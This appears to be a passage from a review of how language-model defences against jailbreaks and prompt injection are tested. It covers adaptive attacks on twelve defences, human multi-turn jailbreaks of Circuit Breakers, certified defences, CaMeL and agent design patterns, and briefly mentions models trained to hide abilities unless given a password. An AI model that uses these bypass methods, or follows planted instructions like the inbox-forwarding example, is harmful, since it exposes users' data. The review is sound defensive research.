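They give several arguments against their own position. A company's product has filters and monitoring around the model, so a method that works on a simplified problem may fail against real attackers. Automated attacks missed some of the most surprising jailbreaks, including very simple rewordings, which people found by experimenting freely with real models. Models are also improving so quickly that results on a small open model may soon be out of date. Finally, language may give defenders an advantage that they lacked with images, because a filter can detect what a request or reply is about. These objections are good reasons to keep testing real systems, but they don't help anyone interpret a success rate measured by an unreliable judge.

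Schwinn and colleagues promised to review their arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part, but they do not appear to have published that review by early December 2026. They wrote that judge models are often only slightly better than guessing, and their group's later measurements in *A Coin Flip for Safety* support this for replies that another judge has already accepted. They also predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test published defences for language models because attacks take too much computing power and human effort, but another group re-tested twelve defences later in 2025.

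## Twelve language model defences tested again in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, much as earlier studies had tested defences for image classifiers. The fourteen researchers included Tramèr and several employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks got past all twelve, in most cases with a success rate above 90%. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

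Designers of such defences had mostly tested them against fixed lists of old attacks. Some also ran a search algorithm such as GCG, but they usually took it unchanged from an earlier paper and gave it little computing time. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the way researchers tested image classifier defences a decade earlier.

### The attackers

Nasr and colleagues invented no new type of attack. Their attacks all repeat the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to write the next batch.

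Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one defence, because they find gradient methods like it unreliable for text.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes an attack, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. After 32 sessions on the same target, a training step adjusts the attacking model to write more attacks like those that scored well. The researchers also gave this model the part of each defence paper that explains the method.

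The search attack leaves the attacking model unchanged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight new versions at a time, and a second model rates each result from 1 to 10. A database keeps attempts that are strong and different from one another, so the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. The search can query the defended system up to 800 times for each goal.

Automated attackers sometimes raise their score without defeating the defence. In one test, the goal was to make the model print a certain phrase, and the attacking model repeated the phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. Language models are known to echo repeated text, regardless of the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

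Nasr and colleagues ran most of their prompt injection tests in *AgentDojo*, a simulated workplace where an AI agent reads e-mail, books trips and does other everyday tasks. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its developers intended it as an environment for designing new attacks, "not a static test suite". But Nasr and colleagues say that the attacks supplied with it are fixed, and that several designers of defences had relied on it to show that their methods worked.

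### The defences

Three of the twelve defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting inserts markers so that the model can tell the user's instructions from material it is only supposed to read. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while their own search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds instructions that its designers computed by testing candidates against known attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG 96%.

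Three other defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, retrain the model. Circuit Breakers has a longer history, told below. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of prompt injections so that it learns to ignore them. StruQ tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. When Nasr and colleagues repeated this test with a reinforcement learning attack, it succeeded every time, usually by imitating messages from the system's operator. MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%.

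MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of the open model Llama 3.3, so comparing the two shows the effect of the training. Its designers measured progress with fixed attacks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%.

Four defences are filters on the model's input or output. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth is Google's Model Armor, and Google has not published how it works. PIGuard was the most effective, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks that got through looked like ordinary office notices, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many genuine notices. Nasr and colleagues add that combining several filters didn't help, though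 they give no figures.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under examination. If that model fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains an injection that redirected it. Its designers reported that it missed almost no injections. Nasr and colleagues found texts that let the second model repeat the word but made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

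MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run it replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent tries to send the same e-mail in both runs, the instruction must have come from the material, not the user. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 when the attacking model was not told how the defence worked. When it was told, it soon began writing instructions that applied only in the first run, and the rate rose to 95%.

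The table shows results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model under attack. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
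| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The often-quoted rise in the attack success rate against Spotlighting, from 1% to over 95%, overstates how much protection Spotlighting lost. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which by itself already held the fixed attack to 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so an adaptive attacker had little protection to remove.

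The fixed attack never worked against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score in that test. The search attack succeeded on 75% of goals against the unprotected model and on 47% to 81% when a defence was present. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would bring these figures close to those for the other models, but they didn't test this.

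### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired an ordinary AgentDojo task with a malicious goal. Participants wrote a text for the agent to read, watched what the agent did and could then try again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, which encouraged people to keep shortening texts that already worked.

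At least one participant beat each challenge. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attack tried, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the participants, between them, succeeded in all.

This comparison favours the people, because it counts a scenario as beaten if any one of them succeeded, whereas the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a skilled individual, and the group did better largely because it was large and varied. Nasr and colleagues still recommend human testing and advise designers to spend some time attacking their own defences by hand, since the designers know best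 where those defences might be weak.

For 30 combinations of a defence and a model, Nasr and colleagues report the share of contest submissions that succeeded with the defence and without it. The share was higher with the defence in 17 of the 30, which the paper doesn't explain. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. So many defences are unlikely to have made models easier to attack. People who had found a working text probably submitted many shorter versions of it, so the share depends on how participants played as well as on how hard the challenge was. MELON is the exception. The share was lower with it on five of six models, and fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one of them, so MELON may have made successful attacks much rarer even though it didn't prevent them.

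### Circuit Breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence intended to escape the cycle of new attacks and new patches. Andy Zou had previously led the work on GCG. The paper argued that there are endless ways to trick a model into a harmful answer, but that the model has to enter a similar internal state to write the answer, whichever trick the attacker uses. A defence could therefore ignore the tricks and disrupt that state.

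As a language model reads and writes, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, its internal representations. The method trains a copy of the model to reduce the quantity

$$L = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\big) + c_r\, \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert .$$

Here h is the representation in the original model and h' the one in the copy. The text x_s is harmful and x_r is harmless. The cosine is 1 if two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the first term pushes the copy's representation of harmful text away from the original's. The second term penalises differences between the two models on harmless text. The weight c_s starts high and falls during training, while c_r starts at zero and rises. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its output typically becomes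 nonsense.

Circuit breakers cut the attack success rate on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with related methods. Its attack success rate was 0% on every test except an attack on its input embeddings, where it was 7.9%. They called circuit breakers "attack-agnostic", but limited the claim to harmful content and to conversations with a single exchange. They reported almost no loss of ability, although the retrained Llama 3 refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

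The following month, Schwinn and Geisler challenged the result for attacks on input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. An attacker with full access can adjust these numbers directly instead of choosing words. Zou and colleagues had reported that such attacks succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama 3, which contradicted earlier findings about how vulnerable models are to them. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges, citing Schwinn and Geisler, that stronger versions tuned separately to each input do break circuit breakers. The attacker must be able to run the model on their own computer, so the finding didn't yet show that an ordinary user could succeed.

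Human testers at the data company Scale AI showed that soon afterwards. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), by Li, Han and colleagues, experienced testers attacked four defences through a chat window, using 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. A success counted only if a human reviewer and then a judge model confirmed it. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, six automated attacks together had succeeded on 8.3% of requests, while the testers succeeded on 51.7%. Against Cygnet, the testers succeeded on 70.4%. Successful attacks took them an average of 14 minutes against Llama 3 and 17 minutes against Cygnet.

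Most of these attacks fell outside the original claim, because Zou and colleagues had claimed protection only for single exchanges, and about 92% of the successful jailbreaks across the four defences needed more than one. Li and colleagues reply that real users hold conversations, so a chatbot's defence has to withstand attacks that span several exchanges. They also found that people broke Cygnet more easily than the plain circuit breakers, although automated tests had rated Cygnet safer.

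Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack then had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. The attack seems to have put each attempt into a single message, so the result contradicts the claim even within the claim's limits.

Zou and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues disagree about what kind of defence Circuit Breakers is. Nasr and colleagues list it under "training against existing attacks", together with StruQ and MetaSecAlign, and write that all three generate attack examples and train on them. According to the 2024 paper, Zou and colleagues trained on harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training, not on jailbreaks. For models that refuse well, such as Llama 3, they removed the requests and kept only the answers. They used known attacks only to choose the method's settings, and these were fixed attacks from HarmBench. Li and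 colleagues also classify the method as attack-agnostic.

The designers' account of the training is therefore more accurate. But "attack-agnostic" can also mean that a defence works against any attack. Their evidence for that claim was a list of attacks, most of them designed before circuit breakers existed, and the later tests refuted the claim.

Circuit breaking does hinder attackers who don't adapt to it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* describes experiments on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A technique that shifts the model's internal state the same way for every input recovered 99% of the hidden ability. When the researchers added circuit breaking to such a model, this technique recovered none of it, and the other fixed methods they tried recovered at most 19%.

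### R2D2

R2D2 is a clearer case of training against one attack. The HarmBench team produced it by adversarial training, the method that had worked best for image classifiers, with GCG as the attack. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) reports HarmBench's figures for R2D2. GCG succeeded on 6% of requests, but two attacks that use a language model to rewrite the request succeeded on 48% and 61%.

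Their own first attempts mostly failed. A prompt template that worked well on other models succeeded on 8% of 50 requests, and adding a computed string raised this only to 12%. They then considered that R2D2 had been trained to refuse inputs produced by GCG, which always consist of a request followed by a string of odd text. They switched to a differently structured prompt that shows the model an example of the behaviour the attacker wants. This prompt succeeded on 90% of requests alone, and on all of them with a computed string added. It was less effective on Llama 2, which had not received R2D2's training.

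Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that testing a model against even a large collection of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate its robustness. R2D2 did resist GCG, so a claim limited to that attack would still have been true. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the training also made R2D2 refuse more harmless requests (10.6%, compared with 2% for the model it was based on) and score lower on conversation skills.

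### Agents and attackers who learn

Six months before *The Attacker Moves Second*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached the same result for AI agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences against prompt injection and bypassed them all, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

Both studies compare an old attack with a stronger new one, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from adapting to the defence and how much from trying more often. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates these effects. Its benchmark, which ICML listed in 2026, has 21 scenarios. In one, an agent must keep a password secret, and in another it must judge a scientific paper while the paper's author tries to slip in a false review score. A language model attacks for up to 15 rounds and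 sees the target's earlier replies, while the target starts afresh each round.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude and GPT and in 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the contests ended. An earlier version of the study, in Jain and colleagues' ICML abstract, gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

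Repetition alone could explain much of this increase, because even a 1% chance per try grows to about 14% over 15 tries. To test this, the researchers reran three scenarios with two attackers that had 15 tries each. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. The other won none, so at least in these scenarios, the attacker needed to learn from its failures.

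Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against a different one. Testing a model with attacks collected on another will therefore produce a low success rate, which is weak evidence that the model is safe.

One of their results is more encouraging for defenders than anything in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to follow its original task if later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%. Fake review scores had succeeded in 13 of 45 contests and now succeeded in none, but the number of leaked passwords stayed at 18 in 45. The attacker had only 15 rounds to adapt, and might have got past the new paragraph with more.

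### Why designers test against known attacks

By 2024 it was well known that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks, but most designers of language model defences did not do this, partly because ready-made attacks were more convenient. HarmBench and AgentDojo come with attacks that anyone can download and run, whereas an adaptive attack requires somebody to study the defence and think of a way round it.

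Fixed attacks also make results comparable. When Zou and colleagues ran the same attacks on circuit breakers and on R2D2, readers could see which model did better on each. Adaptive attacks differ between defences, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures for the twelve defences are not necessarily comparable. A designer who drops the standard tests loses the easiest way to show an improvement over earlier work.

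Good attacks also take a lot of computation or human effort. In its usual configuration, GCG makes 256,000 queries (512 in each of 500 steps) to compute one string of twenty tokens. Human testing costs far more than automated testing, which Li and colleagues suggest may be why most designers avoid it. Their own procedure allowed up to 360 hours of attacks on each defence. No attack on text is as efficient and reliable as the gradient attacks on image classifiers.

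Designers also have an incentive to stop looking for attacks that break their own defences. A designer who finds one has less to publish than a designer who stops looking and reports low attack success rates. If somebody else breaks the defence a year later, the paper has already appeared. Nobody has measured how much this influences researchers, and many of them may have believed their results, as the designers of some broken image defences evidently did.

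Relying on known attacks leads designers to overfit, tuning a defence to those examples instead of the wider problem. In most uses of machine learning, a partly overfitted model is still useful because new cases tend to resemble old ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that this isn't a safe assumption in security, since attackers look for inputs unlike the ones a system was trained on. R2D2 and MetaSecAlign are both examples of this kind of overfitting.

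A low attack success rate can also give people false confidence. A company that believes only 1% of prompt injections work may let an agent read strangers' e-mails and reply without supervision. It would be more careful if it knew that a determined attacker will nearly always succeed.

Poor tests can also lead people to install the wrong defence. Anyone who used the automated results to choose between Cygnet and plain circuit breakers would have picked the one that human attackers broke more often. Defences also take effort and make systems less useful. With PIGuard or Protect AI installed, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. An operator might accept that loss for a filter that stops all injections, but probably not for one that a patient attacker gets past most of the time.

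### Objections to the re-test

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, and a critic could object that few real attackers do. They reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work at all, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with good ciphers. But a filter that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is far less secure than a cipher that no existing computer could break.

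The paper's figures also weaken the objection, at least for the search attack. The median number of tries before that attack first succeeded was between 14 and 46 against Gemini, depending on the defence, and at most 110 against any model. One person with an ordinary account could make that many. The objection is stronger against the reinforcement learning results, including those for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, because that attack involves training a model and the paper doesn't report what it cost.

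Some defences can be beaten with little computing power or skill. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) studies a three-layer defence against attackers who plant false documents where a language model will look them up before answering. It reports that the defence failed when an attacker left out a string the defence was looking for, and says that such a defence has been beaten "by someone who read the specification".

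A related complaint is that Nasr and colleagues report how often attacks succeed but not how much effort or money success takes, so readers can't tell whether a defence made attacks ten times harder. This is only partly fair, because they do count tries for the search attack. On Gemini, the defences raised the median number of tries from 13 to between 14 and 46. The true increase is larger for the better defences, because the median leaves out every goal that the search failed to reach within 800 tries. The paper gives no such count for its other automated attacks, and no prices or working hours for any of them. Other researchers have since directly studied whether a defence can be judged by the effort it demands.

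The filter attacks also assumed an unusually well-informed attacker, who could see the suspicion score the filter gave each attempt. Many real filters reveal only whether they blocked something, and some don't even reveal that. The results for MELON suggest that such knowledge helps but isn't essential, because the attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about the defence.

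Supporters of filters can also argue that an imperfect filter is still worth having because most misuse is casual. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The fixed attack on AgentDojo can represent a casual attacker who copies text from the internet. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON cut its success rate from 30% to zero, so the argument holds for those two if the operator can accept the loss of useful work. It is much weaker for PromptGuard and Model Armor, which let through nearly all of the same attacks.

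### Replies and later practice

Unlike the 2020 study of image classifier defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't report any replies from designers. Li and colleagues showed their results to the designers of the defences they tested before publication and thank Zou and several co-authors for help and feedback, but don't record what the designers thought of the findings. The people who build defences and the people who break them overlap considerably, and some designers took part in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Chawin Sitawarin, who developed and ran its search attack, is one of the designers of StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who helped organise its contest, wrote the description of Prompt Sandwiching that the paper cites. Maksym Andriushchenko, who helped design Circuit Breakers, also led the work that broke R2D2.

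Some designers have begun to attack their own work. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) presents SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents. Its designers ran their attack program again, this time directly against the finished guard. The guard cut the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%, but for attacks in the most difficult category the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. The test was adaptive but mild, because the program had only three rounds to improve each attack.

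Designers also use adaptive attacks to show that older defences fail and a new one is needed. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) first tests two existing defences, Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor. One automated jailbreak attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests with no defence, 97.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 93.4% with SafeHarbor. Another attack's success rate fell further, from 50% with no defence to 39.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% with SafeHarbor. The paper then proposes a defence that learns from the attacks it meets, arguing that ordinary defences stay the same while attackers learn from every failure.

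The practice has spread unevenly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) examined how designers had tested three recent defences for web-browsing agents. One team had trained its defence against adaptive attacks, but only those made of text. Another had tested its guard against a single fixed instruction aimed at it, and the third had not considered attackers who know about the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) raised the same concern about a newer group of defences, which check an agent's actions against fixed rules instead of trying to recognise malicious text. It proposed a standard adaptive test for them, because nobody yet knew whether their low attack success rates would hold against a strong attacker.

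## Defences that rest on a guarantee instead of a list of attacks

Failed attacks were almost the only evidence for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Other researchers try to build defences that rest on a proof or on the structure of the system, so that they also protect against attacks nobody has invented yet. For classifiers and chatbots, these researchers have mostly looked for certificates, which are proofs about how the model itself behaves. For AI agents, they have mostly accepted that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what a fooled model can do.

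### Randomised smoothing

By 2019 researchers could certify small neural networks, but no method that analysed a network directly had worked on one large enough for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, instead certified a new classifier that they built around the network. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used this technique, and Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for it.

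Take an ordinary classifier f and a picture x. The smoothed classifier g makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, runs f on every copy and returns the category that f chose most often. The noise shifts every number in the picture by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f picks the leading category for a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up for a share p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every picture within an L2 (straight-line) distance R of x, where

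$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% corresponds to 0, 90% to about 1.28 and 10% to about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.$$

However cleverly an attacker chooses the change, g keeps its answer as long as the total L2 change stays below 0.64.

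The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier f that would lose the most votes from such a move is one that divides all possible pictures along a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length d, even this classifier gives the leading category a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ converts positions back into shares. In the example, a move of 0.32 lowers the share from 90% to about 74%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from the vote shares alone.

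Nobody can compute the shares exactly, so each certificate needs a large sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading category and 100,000 more to estimate its share, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. The table shows their ImageNet results.

| Certified L2 distance | Correct, with a certificate | Correct when nobody attacks |
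|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the certified distance but lowers ordinary accuracy, because the pictures become harder to recognise. The certified distances are also small. The L∞ limit of 0.031 that many image papers use would permit an L2 change of about 12 in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, four times the largest distance in the table. Zhang counted many papers on certified defences, so lack of interest does not explain why the distances are small.

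### Certificates for text

Smoothing doesn't carry over easily to language models, because researchers can't add a little noise to a sentence as they can to a picture. Instead, they usually set a limit on how many tokens the attacker may change or add, and try to prove that no attack within that limit will work.

The simplest proof of this kind concerns erase-and-check, a method for filtering harmful requests from the 2023 paper *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The filter checks the message as it stands, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request as harmful, it will catch the disguised message too, whichever tokens the attacker added.

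The number of versions the filter has to check grows very quickly when the attacker has more freedom. If a message is 60 tokens long and the attacker may have inserted a block of up to 20 anywhere in it, the filter has to check 1,011 versions. If the attacker may have scattered 20 separate tokens through the message, there are more than four quadrillion. Each extra version also makes the filter more likely to mistake a harmless message for a harmful one. And the guarantee covers only additions to a request that the filter already recognises as harmful, so it doesn't help against an attacker who rewords the request.

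SmoothLLM, which Robey describes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, adapts smoothing to jailbreaks. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and follows the majority. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. This is plausible for the odd strings that GCG computes, but much less so for a jailbreak written as a fictional story, which is still readable with a few characters changed. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also found that SmoothLLM and Llama Guard added more overhead than any other defence in its comparison.

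Chen and colleagues, whose white-box attack failed to break some randomised defences, also computed certificates for defences of this kind without assuming that attacks are fragile. For one defence, the certificate covered about two changed tokens on average, or about six tokens at the end of the prompt. Their attack had used twenty tokens, and nobody knows whether a working attack exists between six and twenty.

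Researchers are still refining these methods. *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing with clustering and noise removal. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents certificates for the text a model generates and the tools an agent calls. These certificates protect against tampering with the training data, but not against attacks made through prompts.

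### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

An agent that sends e-mail can do harm through its actions, but ordinary software can control those actions even if nobody can prove anything about the model. In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answers under labels, which the privileged model can use without seeing the answers.

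CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this design. Its designers described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had spent years breaking other people's defences. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example. A user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. From this request alone, the privileged model writes a short program, roughly like this:

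```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address is Bob's?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program line by line.

Suppose the e-mail contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model finished the program before the interpreter fetched the e-mail and never reads that e-mail, so the instruction can't add a forwarding step. The quarantined model does read the instruction and may well be influenced by it, but it can only return a value. The interpreter accepts that value only if it has the form of an e-mail address.

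The dual LLM pattern alone does not stop an attacker from changing a value the plan uses, such as Bob's address. A planted sentence might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the unchanged plan would then send the reminder to the attacker. If the user had asked the agent to send Bob a confidential document, the attacker would receive it.

CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an e-mail, so it counts as untrusted, and so does anything the program computes from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags and allows or denies the action. If the policy for sending e-mail requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops at the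 last line and can ask the user to approve the address.

This guarantee does not depend on how the attacker phrases the instruction. The search attack that defeated prompt-injection filters tried many phrasings, but here no phrasing can add a line to the program.

### What CaMeL costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo tests while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests confirmed the security but often found a large loss of useful work.

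In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran the most detailed comparison, using 15 open models, 13 of them small. They compared their own design, also called CapLite, with CaMeL and three other systems in which the agent's own model writes something that ordinary software then enforces. In CapLite the model proposes its actions before reading any untrusted text, and fixed rules then block any recipient, amount or destination that the user's request doesn't state. Each system faced 13,935 attacks.

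| System | What the model writes | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Planned steps and a checklist | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
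| CapLite | A plan, which fixed rules check | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL cut successful attacks by 99%, but agents using it completed less than half as many ordinary tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. Much of the loss came from programming errors. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs, and each failure could lead to up to ten rounds of repairs. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest, so the loss should be smaller for models that program better.

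*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL reduced task completion less for stronger models. In its benchmark, one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These figures probably understate the full loss, because the researchers ran CaMeL without policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policy checks on halved CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

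Estimates of the overhead vary with the model and the method. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent.

CaMeL can look worse than a filter in tests with fixed attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that 2.5% of newly written attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of tasks, while 7.5% succeeded against a filter called PromptArmor, which completed 90%. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so PromptArmor may have let through only two more attacks than CaMeL. An operator who expects only fixed attacks would reasonably choose the filter. But an attacker who keeps rewording an injection may eventually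 get past a filter, as happened with every filter that Nasr and colleagues tested, whereas rewording does not change CaMeL's plan.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs and to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six patterns that do this to different degrees, including the dual LLM pattern and the kind of program that CaMeL writes.

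The other four patterns are simpler. In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never reads the result. In the plan-then-execute pattern, it fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model examines each document and may return only a simple value. An agent collecting invoices could still mistake a malicious file for an invoice, but instructions in the file can't make the agent send other files. The context-minimisation pattern protects against hostile users. For example, a car dealer's chatbot turns the customer's question into a database query and then deletes the question, so hidden instructions in it can't make the chatbot offer a discount.

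Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a shorter test. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injections reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, for example from a person who approves its actions.

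Meta's example is an assistant that manages somebody's e-mail. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker, which works only if the assistant has all three properties. The developer can stop the attack by removing any one of them, which means letting the assistant read mail from trusted senders only, keeping it away from real private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The rule is easy to apply because it requires no new software, but it is coarse. Meta states that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes, false statements in its replies, or spam, which an agent without private data can still send.

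### What the guarantees leave out

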